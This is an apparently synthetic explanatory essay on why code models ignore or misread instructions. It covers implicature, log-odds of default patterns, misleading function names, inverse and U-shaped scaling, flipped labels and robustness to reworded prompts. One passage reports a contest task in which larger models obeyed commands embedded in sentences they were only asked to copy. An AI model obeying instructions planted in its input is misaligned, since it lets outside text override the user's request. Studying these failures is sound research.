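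Kou and colleagues cut the reasoning short at various points and forced an answer to see where the change occurred. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" for 35.8% of the items. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens of reasoning, then fell to 1.1% by the end. The model favoured what a speaker would normally mean early in its reasoning, but later switched to what the word strictly entails.

The same models mostly understood indirect answers, like Juan's about having to work, as well as before or better, so they did not become more literal in general. Even for "some", the pattern had exceptions. Reasoning made the "not all" reading more common in DeepSeek-V4, and in Claude models it made that reading more or less common depending on the question's format.

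The effect of reasoning did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Reasoning lowered the "not all" reading by 37.2 points in Qwen3-4B, 21.8 in the 14B model and 51.3 in the 32B model. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because the developers trained the smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from larger ones and the 32B model through a longer, separate process.

Kou and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo-3 7B saved at successive stages of training, with each version answering without reasoning first. Later training made the model more literal about the word "some" but less literal about indirect answers. The base version took "some" to mean "not all" in 75.6% of cases, compared with 39.7% after training on written-out reasoning and 32.1% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, accuracy on indirect answers from the dataset of Ruis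 and colleagues rose from 67.0% to 76.8%, then fell to 74.7%.

In Tülu-3, the "not all" reading fell from 46.2% to 14.1% with training on preferences between answers. A Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 chose "not all" in 85.9% of cases, compared with 41.0% for its base model. These versions can differ in several respects, so the comparisons don't identify which part of the training was responsible. *Understand the Implication* (2025) reports that training on written-out reasoning about implied meanings raised accuracy by 11.12 percentage points across three model families.

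A literal reading of "some" or "or" is often what a programmer wants. If a comment says to stop when some of the tests fail, the program should also stop when all of them do, and Python's `or` is true when both conditions are true. A shift towards logical readings that makes a model worse at conversation could therefore make its code more correct. These experiments used English sentences, not programming prompts, so they don't show how often that happens. But they make it doubtful that a model has a single level of literalness that rises or falls with size.

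### Whether a base model interprets anything

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call a model's reading literal. One could object that a base model such as CodeGen-Mono only continues text and doesn't interpret prompts. On Grice's account, a listener attributes an intention to the speaker, and the training objective doesn't require a model to do that.

The objection is partly right. Real files contain broken code, so a program that fails the user may still be a reasonable prediction. It would therefore be a mistake to treat "taking the prompt literally" as a policy of the larger model, and the CodeGen samples give no evidence of one.

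But people rarely go through Grice's steps either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its own readers understand a sentence immediately, without such reasoning. Grice himself allowed that a listener may grasp an implicature by intuition, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. So the lack of explicit reasoning about the speaker doesn't settle whether a model responds to implied meaning.

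Researchers can measure how a model's output depends on the prompt. For base models, the test by Ruis and colleagues uses only the probabilities of two continuations. After five worked examples, GPT-3 gave the right continuation the higher probability in 68.7% of cases. When the researchers gave two instruction-trained models examples with random answers, the models' scores did not fall, which suggests that worked examples mainly show a model the format. If that also holds for GPT-3, its continuations already carried some information about what people imply, though much less than people's own answers do.

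The same method would work on "Reverse digits". One could give the 16.1B model the text up to `num =` and compare the probabilities of an opening quotation mark and a digit, then repeat the measurement with "as a string" deleted. If the phrase made the quotation mark much more likely but the digit was still more likely, the instruction had an effect and something outweighed it. If the probabilities hardly changed, the phrase had little influence on the model's choice at that point.

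## How familiar code patterns outweigh instructions

Comparing a model's probabilities with and without "as a string" in the prompt would show how strongly the model favours an integer when the type is left open, and how far the phrase moves it towards a string. The program it generates reflects only the combined effect of the two.

### Adding up the log-odds

Suppose that only two tokens can follow `num =`: a digit, which starts an integer, and a quotation mark, which starts a string. The log-odds of the integer are

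L = ln [P(integer) / P(string)].

A positive value means the integer is more likely, and a negative value means the string is. The log-odds L convert back to a probability as P(integer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

Let b be the log-odds when the prompt lacks the phrase "as a string", and let s be the change that the phrase causes. With the phrase in the prompt, L = b + s. This is true by definition, so it doesn't explain anything by itself, but it keeps the default and the instruction apart. Here are two models with invented numbers:

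| Invented model | Default b | Shift s | Total L | Integers without the phrase | Integers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 73% | 27% |
| Large | +3.0 | −2.5 | +0.5 | 95% | 62% |

The phrase divides the odds of an integer by about 12 in the large model and about 7 in the small one. But the large model still writes the integer more than twice as often, because it was so much more likely to write it without the phrase.

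The ranking reverses if the effect is measured in percentage points, because the phrase lowers the share of integers by 46 points in the small model and by 33 in the large one. Log-odds suit this question better because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale, whereas the same evidence changes a percentage less when that percentage starts near 0 or 100.

Bayes' rule gives the shift a meaning. For a perfect predictor of the training files, and a phrase that is rare in them, s is approximately

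ln [P(phrase | an integer follows) / P(phrase | a string follows)].

If "as a string" were 20 times as common before strings as before integers, s would be −ln 20, or about −3.0. If programmers' comments were always accurate, the phrase would never come before an integer, so it would rule one out. But many comments are wrong or out of date, so even a perfect predictor would give them only limited weight. A model that predicts its training files better therefore won't necessarily follow instructions better.

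Sampling settings can turn a modest difference between models into a large one. With two candidate tokens, a temperature of 0.2 multiplies the log-odds by five. The small model would then write the integer 0.7% of the time and the large one 92% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would make these rates 0% and 100%.

Nijkamp and colleagues do not report b or s for CodeGen-Mono. The larger model could have failed on "as a string" because its default was stronger, its response to the phrase was weaker, or both.

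### Why "return" is a different case

In "Matrix condition number", the word "return" in the prompt pushes the model towards the failure. Let L now be the log-odds of a function definition against a plain statement. The first three turns are all plain statements, which presumably makes b negative. "Return" raises L because the keyword occurs only inside functions in working Python code, and a comment about returning something usually describes a function. The model writes a definition when this increase outweighs the evidence from the earlier turns.

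A general tendency to follow the prompt's wording more closely would have made the integer failure less likely and the "return" failure more likely. Stronger associations from the training files could produce both failures, with one association linking numbers in assignments to bare digits and the other linking "return" to function definitions. This explanation is simpler than literalness, but it is based on the same two samples.

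### Other explanations of the CodeGen failures

Chance could account for some of the gap between the two models. It has little effect on any one problem, but a search through 115 problems for large gaps will find some that are due only to chance. If two equally good models each passed half the time on every problem, the largest gap in one model's favour would typically be about 13 percentage points, so a gap of 50 points would need another explanation.

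The larger model might also prefer functions whatever the prompt says. Nijkamp and colleagues selected their training files by file extension. If they kept ordinary Python files and left out notebooks, which have a different extension, the models would have learned mostly from modules, where programmers put most of their code into functions. The benchmark's prompts are more like a notebook, with short commands that run from top to bottom. If the larger model learned the style of modules better, it might wrap its code in a function even when the instruction said "print".

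The printed programs give some evidence against this. Across the four problems, 13 turns contain neither the word "return" nor a request for a function, and the larger model wrote plain statements in all of them. The smaller model did add an unrequested function, in "Cup swap". Nijkamp and colleagues chose these samples to illustrate other points, so the count is only suggestive.

A third possible cause is the last stage of training, which used only Python. Both models went through it, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it may have affected the larger model more. Because of its larger batches, the 16.1B model made about 4.2 passes through the Python data, compared with 2.1 for the 2.7B model. Giving the same prompts to CodeGen-Multi, the version before this stage, would show whether the failures were already there.

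Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, training on modules could make a model more likely to write functions by default, and the word "return" could then be enough to make it write one.

### When a function's name contradicts its description

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, deliberately provoked failures of this kind. They took their hypotheses from psychological research on systematic errors in human judgement. For each one, they altered prompts in a way that should not change the right answer and measured how far accuracy fell. They then checked whether the wrong programs contained the predicted error. This check matters because an odd prompt can lower accuracy for many reasons.

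The experiments tested a version of Codex that probably had 12 billion parameters, and some also tested CodeGen-Mono, which has about 6 billion. Both models used greedy decoding.

In the experiment closest to the CodeGen cases, a prompt asked Codex for a function that computes one thing and has a name that suggests another. One example is a function that sums its inputs and is called `product_plus_2`. A correct program would add the inputs and keep the misleading name. Codex often used the name as a formula instead, multiplying the inputs and adding 2. The results, in per cent, depended somewhat on where the name appeared:

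| Position of the contradictory name | Correct | Follows the name | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such name | 100.0 | – | 0.0 |
| Within the description | 4.4 | 80.0 | 15.6 |
| In the function's first line, below the description | 4.4 | 70.0 | 25.6 |
| In the function's first line, above the description | 4.6 | 51.7 | 43.7 |

Jones and Steinhardt suggest that programs on GitHub may match their function names more often than their descriptions. If so, the name predicts the code that follows better than the description does, and a model that predicts files well will tend to rely on the name. The model then follows a default pattern instead of the instruction, which may have happened with "as a string" in "Reverse digits".

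The fall from 100% to about 4% exaggerates how fragile Codex was in general. Jones and Steinhardt started from prompts that Codex already solved, so the 100% was guaranteed. The 90 prompts are variations on only three tasks (a sum, a difference and a product), each combined with names built from the same three operations and ten numbers. In three of these combinations, such as `sum_plus_0` for a sum, the name doesn't seem to conflict with the task, and these may account for most of the four correct answers in the first two layouts. With greedy decoding, Codex would fail every time even if it gave the wrong formula only slightly more probability than the right one.

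When the name came first, 43.7% of the programs were "other errors", which followed neither the name nor the description. The contradiction evidently disrupted Codex in ways that its tendency to follow the name doesn't explain.

### Frequent operations and nearby code

A more natural conflict arises when a prompt asks for two operations in an unfamiliar order. Programmers often square numbers and then add them, for instance to compute a distance, but less often add them and then square the sum. Jones and Steinhardt combined three operations on two numbers with four operations on one number, which made 12 pairs. Codex was right in 50% of cases when the prompt asked for the single-number operation first, and in 17% when they reversed the order. Of the programs that became wrong after the reversal, 75% used the more familiar order.

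In one of these failures, Codex was asked to square the sum of the inputs. It correctly named its function `square_sum` but then summed the squares. The prompt's wording clearly influenced the output but did not determine the calculation.

With 12 pairs, these percentages correspond to six and two correct programs. In a second version, Jones and Steinhardt put the description under the function's first line, as many programmers do. Accuracy was 54.1%, and 27.2% of the errors replaced the rarer order with the familiar one, while none did the reverse. These percentages fit 11 errors on 24 prompts, so the bias may have affected three programs. Jones and Steinhardt did not count how often each order occurs on GitHub, so the link to frequency is a plausible guess.

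Code earlier in the prompt can have an even stronger effect. Jones and Steinhardt placed an unrelated, unfinished function before each otherwise unchanged HumanEval problem. The function's body was a single line such as `pass` or `return False`. Averaged over five such lines, 81% of Codex's programs and 70.7% of CodeGen's repeated the line, compared with 4.5% and 0% without the extra function. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6% for Codex and from 25.6% to between 1.5% and 11.0% for CodeGen. Codex even copied `return False` into functions whose first line specified a different return value.

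A file with one unfinished function often has more, so it is reasonable for a model to predict another. Chen and colleagues similarly found that Codex writes worse code when the preceding code has bugs. This also suggests that a user who builds a program step by step gives the model much more than instructions, because every line already written is evidence about the next.

The models also copied parts of functions. In another experiment, Jones and Steinhardt gave them the first lines of a correct solution. Before these lines, the prompt contained a function that began with the same lines but then wrongly looped over its inputs and printed them. With one correct line in the prompt, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 29.9% for Codex and from 32.9% to 20.5% for CodeGen. Codex used the misleading loop in 60.6% of its programs, but only 39.4% were exact copies of the faulty function. The other programs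 with the loop combined it with other code, and a few of these passed the tests.

In the most worrying experiment, the prompts asked Codex for a function that deletes every file that imports all the packages on a list. When the list was `statsmodels`, `plotly`, `seaborn` and `scipy`, Codex wrote code that deletes any file that imports `statsmodels`, whether or not it imports the others. Codex was right on 90% of the prompts that listed one or two packages, but it wrote code that wrongly deletes files for at least 80% of those that listed three or more.

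Jones and Steinhardt interpret this as the model replacing a complicated condition with a simpler one. Codex more often checked only the first package as the lists grew longer, which fits their interpretation. However, the prompt's wording also changed, from "both" for two packages to "all of" for three or more, and this change may explain some of the sudden drop between two and three. Either way, the instruction was explicit and the error would have destroyed a user's files.

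The experiments on function names, the order of operations and file deletion used only Codex, because CodeGen often produced nonsense when given such instructions. Jones and Steinhardt tested one size of each model family, so their results don't show whether larger models are more prone to these errors. Comparing Codex with CodeGen wouldn't show this either, because the two differ in training data as well as size.

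### Removing cues from the prompt

A contradictory name shows that a model uses names, but not how much it normally depends on them. Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, removed cues instead. They replaced the function's name with `func`, deleted keywords from the problem description, or left out the worked examples. An automatic filter allowed them to delete a keyword only if the rest of the prompt seemed to contain the same information. For example, they could delete the word "list" if the function's first line already identified the input as a list.

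These are some of the pass rates on HumanEval, in per cent, with one attempt per problem:

| Prompt | CodeGen-Mono 6B | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1 | 49.4 |
| Name replaced | 18.2 | 44.5 |
| Examples removed | 20.4 | 41.4 |
| All removable keywords deleted | 13.9 | 37.1 |
| Name replaced and keywords deleted | 11.5 | 24.2 |

Replacing the function's name with `func` reduced the number of correct programs by 30% for CodeGen and 10% for Codex. A good programmer would hardly notice the change, since the function's purpose is still in the description. These losses are much smaller than the collapse that Jones and Steinhardt produced, as one would expect if a name contributes to the log-odds of a correct program. For example, if a helpful name adds 2 to the log-odds, replacing it with `func` lowers them by 2, while replacing it with an equally strong misleading name lowers them by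 4.

Mouselinos and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the description and use the name as a fallback. Their averages across models give this only modest support, since deleting the keywords lowered performance by 22% and replacing the name lowered it by 19%. But this comparison understates the description's importance, because the filter let them delete only words that seemed redundant.

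One of their examples looks more like literal reading than either of the CodeGen cases. The task was to determine whether a list of integers contains two distinct elements that sum to zero. With the original prompt, the code model InCoder compared every pair and got it right. Without the informative name and the examples, it wrote `any(sum(x) == 0 for x in l)`. Each piece corresponds to a phrase in the description: `any` to "if there are", `sum(x) == 0` to "sum to zero", and `for x in l` to the elements of the list. But `x` is a single integer, which Python can't sum, so the program crashes. The model translated the phrases one at a time without combining them into the operation they describe.

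### Missing information in students' prompts

These experiments used prompts that researchers had altered. In people's own prompts, the most common problem may instead be missing information that the model needs. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a function's first line and a few test cases, wrote a description for the Codex model code-davinci-002, and could try again if the code failed.

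Experienced teachers listed the pieces of information, or clues, that each task required. In one task, the function computes a grocery bill with tax. A student explained the calculation correctly but did not mention rounding, and the code failed. When the student added that the result should have two decimal places, the code passed. Students' last prompts succeeded 90% of the time when they contained all the clues, but only 29% of the time when they lacked even one.

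The pattern also held for newer models given the same final prompts. Llama 3.1 70B passed 57% of the time with all the clues and 16% with some missing, and GPT-4o's rates were 86% and 46%. These are correlations, and students who include everything may also write more clearly. The comparison is also slightly circular, because the teachers drew up the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained.

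To test the effect of wording directly, Lucchetti and colleagues swapped technical terms in 953 of the prompts and generated 200 programs for each version with each of three models. Replacing unconventional terms with standard ones produced no reliable improvement, and the reverse sometimes made results worse, though usually not by much. Calling a list a "set" was among the most harmful changes, probably because a set is a different data type in Python.

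Changing "return" to "print" or "display" also lowered the pass rates of all three models, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3.1. The students' tasks needed functions that return a value, so the new verbs were wrong. The CodeGen case, "Matrix condition number", had the opposite mismatch, since the task needed printed output and the prompt used "return". A model that ignored the difference between returning and printing would do better on these badly worded prompts but worse on precise ones.

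Some prompts failed even though they contained every clue. One student asked for the total mass of all the planets in a dictionary, explaining that the function should add an entry "if the key is a planet". The function's input was named `planets`, and the model wrote `if key in planets`. That condition is true of every key in the dictionary, so the program also added the entries that weren't planets. The model had treated an ordinary word as a variable name, an error similar to treating an ordinary verb as a keyword.

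Such failures were rare among the final prompts. If 90% of the complete prompts succeeded, at most 10% could have failed because the model overrode or misread an instruction. For this model on beginners' tasks, missing information was a much bigger problem than the model ignoring clear instructions. But better information would not have prevented the CodeGen failure involving "as a string", because that instruction was already in the prompt.

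### Misleading names and reworded prompts in newer models

Later experiments, which test somewhat different conflicts, show that newer models are still sensitive to names and wording. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) replaced words in task descriptions with synonyms and counted the worst result over several rewordings. On Java problems, the coding model Magicoder's score fell from 63% to 36%, and a Qwen coding model's fell from 55% to 16%. The 6-billion-parameter CodeGen-Multi's score fell from 15% to 4%.

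Across Java, C++ and JavaScript, Magicoder lost 40% to 49% of its passes, compared with 52% to 72% for that CodeGen model. The Qwen model lost 45% to 70%, so the newer models weren't uniformly more robust. A worst-case score also makes models look more fragile than a user would normally find them. Swapping in a synonym can also change the meaning of a technical description, as when "set" replaces "list".

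Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, put names in conflict with code. They gave models the start of a HumanEval solution, without the description, and asked them to finish it. In one version they replaced the names of functions and variables with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`. In another, they used names from an unrelated program. The renaming did not change what the code did. The pass rates, in per cent, were these:

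| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Without a description, a name may be legitimate evidence of what the programmer wants, but the models could usually work out the task from the code alone. They did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better. Misleading names reduced the number of correct programs by 17% to 34%, so these names must have led the models away from evidence in the code that they could otherwise use.

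Shen and colleagues confirmed the direction of the effect in a separate test. They showed models code with two descriptions, one of the code itself and one of the program that had supplied the misleading names. GPT-4o mini chose the correct description 99% of the time when the code had its original names or placeholders, but only 76% of the time when it had the misleading names.

The effect of variable names nearly disappeared when the surrounding code made the type clear. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify the types of 317 such variables. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences from the original names was statistically significant. If the other evidence is strong enough, a name can shift the log-odds of a model's possible answers without changing which one it gives.

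Misleading names in code can also hurt models that reason before answering. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked models to predict the output of short programs. Two small reasoning models were less accurate when the names were misleading than when they were meaningless. Accuracy fell from 64.2% to 51.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and from 44.0% to 34.2% for SmolLM3-3B. In an earlier study, 50 computer science students who did the same tasks were about equally accurate in both conditions (38.7% and 38.0%).

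*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent model in these studies, kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. This is a milder fault than writing the wrong program, since the code may still work, but the names could mislead the next person or model that reads it.

None of these newer experiments sets a function's name against a written instruction, as the test in which Codex fell to about 4% did. Their effects may be smaller because the models are better or because the conflict is easier to resolve. Shen and colleagues took their names from unrelated programs, whereas `product_plus_2` states a conflicting formula for a one-line function. Giving the original 90 prompts to a current coding model would help separate these explanations. If the model had open weights, researchers could also measure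 how much the name and the description each shift the log-odds.

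## How these errors change with model size

Nijkamp and colleagues' claim is about model size, but most of the experiments on names and familiar code tested only one size of each model. A larger model predicts its training text better, which may strengthen its default patterns, but it also makes better use of the prompt, which may help it depart from them. Experiments have found both effects, and the outcome depends on the task and on how the prompt expresses the unusual request.

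### Four causes of inverse scaling

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. According to McKenzie, it received 99 submissions, 11 of which won a prize. The organizers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on the tasks. The largest model took about 100,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. People find the tasks easy, and paid annotators agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

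In all but one of the winning tasks, the model has a choice of two answers, and the one with the higher probability counts as its choice. McKenzie sorts the tasks by four hypothesized causes. Here is one task for each:

| Hypothesized cause | Example | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 4 | 3 |
| Unwanted imitation | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
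| Distractor task | Say which of these a beagle is not: a dog or a pigeon | Pigeon | Dog |
| Misleading examples | Judge a bet that won against terrible odds, after ten examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost | Bad decision | Good decision |

A strong prior is something the model learned in training that outweighs the prompt. Unwanted imitation means the model repeats mistakes that people make in the training text, such as a common error in logic. A distractor is an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if it had no "not". The examples of bets are all correct, but they also fit the wrong rule that a bet was good if it won.

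"Reverse digits" most closely matches a strong prior, since a default pattern may have outweighed the words "as a string". Unwanted imitation of files with inaccurate comments could produce the same error.

The "return" failure in "Matrix condition number" looks more like a distractor task, because defining a function that returns True or False is a common exercise and resembles what the user wanted. But the failure doesn't fully fit McKenzie's account, in which small models do about as well as guessing because they can do neither task, and larger ones reliably do the easier one. The CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters did the real task correctly. Misleading examples are unlikely to have caused either failure, since the prompts had no worked examples.

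### Swapping two Python functions

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant test for code, which uses swapped Python built-in functions. Normally, `len` gives the length of something and `print` displays it. After the line `len, print = print, len` swaps them, `len(print(x))` displays the length of `x`, and the usual `print(len(x))` no longer does.

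Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from GitHub, each with a description and at least two built-in functions. For each one, they wrote a prompt that began with a line swapping two of these built-ins, followed by the function's first line and description. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to two versions of the rest of the function, the original code, which is wrong because it ignores the swap, and the correct code, which exchanges the two names.

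Every model scored in this way gave the wrong version a higher probability every time. Accuracy was therefore zero at all sizes, so the experiment compared losses instead. The loss is −ln p, where p is the right version's share of the two versions' combined probability. It is 0.69 when both versions are equally likely, 4.6 when the right version's share is 1%, and 6.9 when its share is 0.1%. Inverse scaling in this experiment means that larger models give the wrong version a larger share of the probability, not that they choose it more often.

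These are the correlations between log model size and log average loss. A positive number means that larger models did worse.

| Model family | Correlation of loss with size |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 0.97 |
| OPT (Meta) | 0.94 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 0.94 |
| CodeGen-Multi (Salesforce) | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-Mono (Salesforce) | 0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 0.01 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | −1.00 |

The correlation for Codex means very little because it comes from only two models, and any two points with different losses give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. The general text models GPT-3 and OPT clearly got worse with size. The performance of CodeGen-Mono, the family on which the original claim about literal reading was based, barely changed with size.

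This result fits poorly with the claim that larger models take prompts more literally. The swap line has one exact meaning in Python, so the correct version is also the most literal reading of the prompt. Loss should therefore have fallen with size if larger CodeGen-Mono models took prompts more literally, and risen if familiar patterns increasingly outweighed the prompt. The results show neither trend, although four sizes are too few to rule out a modest one.

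The CodeGen-Mono models did worse than the CodeGen-Multi models they were initialized from. This fits the suggestion that extra training on Python alone strengthened their default patterns. Training data can therefore matter even when model size stays the same.

An important limitation of the experiment as a test of code generation is that it compares only two versions of each function, whereas a model writing its own code could avoid both swapped functions or start by swapping them back. Such swaps are also rare, and a programmer who saw one might suspect a mistake or a joke, though Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that some popular libraries redefine built-in names.

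They also showed both versions to four chat models and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude and Claude Instant were right 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 less than 4%. Guessing would have scored 50%. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, but the results show that the error wasn't confined to small models or to models without instruction training.

### Trends that reverse

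A downward trend among small and medium-sized models may not continue in larger ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Four of the tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six showed U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls and then recovers as models grow, and performance on the remaining task improved steadily.

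Some of the scores, in per cent, were these. The rows with a worked example use the same example with and without written-out reasoning.

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine, one worked example | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Redefine, one example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
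| Memo Trap, one worked example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Memo Trap, one example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |

The largest model mostly solved Hindsight Neglect, the task about bets. In Memo Trap, a model has to give a well-known saying a new ending, for example by finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Scores on this task fell and then rose as models got larger, but the largest model still did worse than the smallest.

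Redefine, the task with the new value for π, kept getting worse. It is also the task most like the CodeGen failure with "as a string". In the worked example, the model is told to view a number as text, without computing anything, and to give the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, because the text begins with 9, but a model that adds the numbers gets 1107 and answers 1. As in "Reverse digits", the model has to treat as text something it would normally treat as a number.

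The smallest model's 71.5% on Redefine probably overstates its ability to use a new definition. A model that hasn't learned the first digit of π has no usual answer to override, and it could get the right answer by copying a digit from the prompt. Accuracy may therefore fall with size partly because larger models have learned the usual answers, even if their ability to use a new definition stays the same or improves.

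Wei and colleagues suggest that U-shaped scaling occurs because medium-sized models can do a distractor task but not the real one, while large models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. It fits Hindsight Neglect better than it fits Redefine, since encoding more facts about π doesn't obviously make a model better at disregarding them. McKenzie also considers future results on strong-prior tasks hard to predict. GPT-4, for instance, was almost perfect on the logic task about John's pet but did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

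Performance can also improve with model size and then worsen. In one prize task, the model had to copy or capitalize sentences without obeying commands inside them. McKenzie reports that the loss first fell as models became able to copy the sentences, then rose as still larger models began to obey the commands. This somewhat resembles the "return" case, in which the larger model also gave a word in the prompt a role the user didn't intend.

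### Learning from contradictory examples

One worked example stopped the decline on Redefine, and larger models can benefit even more from many examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports an experiment with flipped labels. For example, a prompt might label every favourable film review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model that follows the examples should then label the next review the wrong way round.

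Each prompt had 16 examples per label, and the researchers flipped the labels on an increasing proportion of them. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the flipped labels would score below 50%. Small models' scores fell only slightly, so they were still using the ordinary meanings of the labels. Large models' scores fell well below 50%. Larger models were therefore better at overriding what they had learned in training, contrary to the trend on Redefine.

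The amount of evidence in the prompt may explain the difference. Redefine states the new meaning once, whereas these prompts illustrate it more than thirty times. In terms of log-odds, larger models may have stronger defaults but respond even more strongly to repeated evidence. Examples don't always change the trend. McKenzie reports that adding examples raised the scores of DeepMind's Gopher models on Redefine at every size, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones. The CodeGen prompts are closer to the original version of Redefine, because "as a string" appears once, without an example.

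A later test of small models had similar results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that when all the labels were inverted, 51.6% of the models' answers on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another matched the inverted labels. This is hardly better than guessing between two labels. The examples evidently disrupted the models' usual answers without teaching them the new rule.

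Training can change how well a model of any size follows flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes additional training on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so a model has to work out each label's meaning from the examples. This training made models of every size much better at following flipped labels than ordinary instruction training did, although it included no flipped labels. A trend with size in one model family may therefore reflect how its developers trained the models.

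### The CodeGen models on reworded prompts

The swapped functions test an unusual instruction. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to everyday use by testing whether a model still solves a problem when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. It includes the same CodeGen-Mono models as the original claim, with 2.7 and 16.1 billion parameters.

They altered the descriptions of the HumanEval problems in ten ways. Some changes introduced typing errors or random capital letters, while others replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased a sentence by translating it into German and back. They made five random versions of each change and counted a problem as robustly solved only if the model solved every version. Converted from percentages into numbers of problems out of 164, the results were these:

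| Result for CodeGen-Mono | 2.7B | 6.1B | 16.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the original description | 38 | 43 | 50 |
| Solved with every altered description | 20 | 17 | 21 |
| Result changed with at least one altered description | 34 | 45 | 58 |

The largest model solved 12 more problems than the smallest with the original descriptions, but only one more with every altered description. Its additional successes depended heavily on the exact wording. This is the best evidence that the larger model is more sensitive to how a prompt is worded, and it comes from a whole benchmark, unlike the two selected samples.

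The largest model was, however, less sensitive to changes in function names than the smallest, in proportion to the number of problems each could solve. When Wang and colleagues altered the names, for example by adding typos or changing how the words were joined, the smallest model robustly solved 23 problems and the largest robustly solved 35. This increase of 12 was as large as the increase with the original prompts.

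The 16.1B model could still make surprising mistakes. One problem asks for a function that removes the lowercase letters from a string. The model's code correctly kept only the capitals when the function was named `remove_lowercase`, but converted the whole string to lower case when it was named `removeLowercase`.

Wang and colleagues also tested changes to the layout and structure of partly written code. Averaged over all their tests, the worst-case pass rate rose from 17.4% for the smaller model to 21.7% for the larger one. The share of problems on which a change affected the result also rose, from 27.9% to 35.9%. They take this second increase as a sign that the larger model may be overfitting, meaning that it relies too much on details of its training data.

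The second increase is partly a by-product of ability, because a model that solves nothing under any wording has no results that can change. GPT-J, one of the weakest models in the comparison, had some of the lowest rates of change. Many of the alterations were typing errors, so a failure doesn't mean that the model read the words too literally. Still, a model can improve on average while losing more when the prompt is imperfect, as Chen and colleagues also found with prompts that contain bugs.

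### When larger models write too much

Larger models can also do worse on some problems for reasons unrelated to how they interpret the prompt. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of these problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed those with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

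Hakim argues that larger models do worse because they write long answers and introduce errors as they elaborate. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, once with the standard prompt and once with a request for a short answer. The limit for mathematics problems, for example, was 50 words. The large models' median answer fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4% to 81.3%, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from 44.2 percentage points to 14.8.

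The large models overtook the small ones on two of the five problem sets, one in mathematics and one in science. The gap grew slightly on reading comprehension, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. The large models were less accurate when asked for the answer alone than when asked for a short explanation, so some reasoning helped.

These results probably overstate the effect of length. Hakim chose the problems because large models had failed on them, and almost any change to the prompt will fix some failures chosen this way. The four large models also had an unusually large gap to close, which is why Hakim calls the reduction an upper bound.

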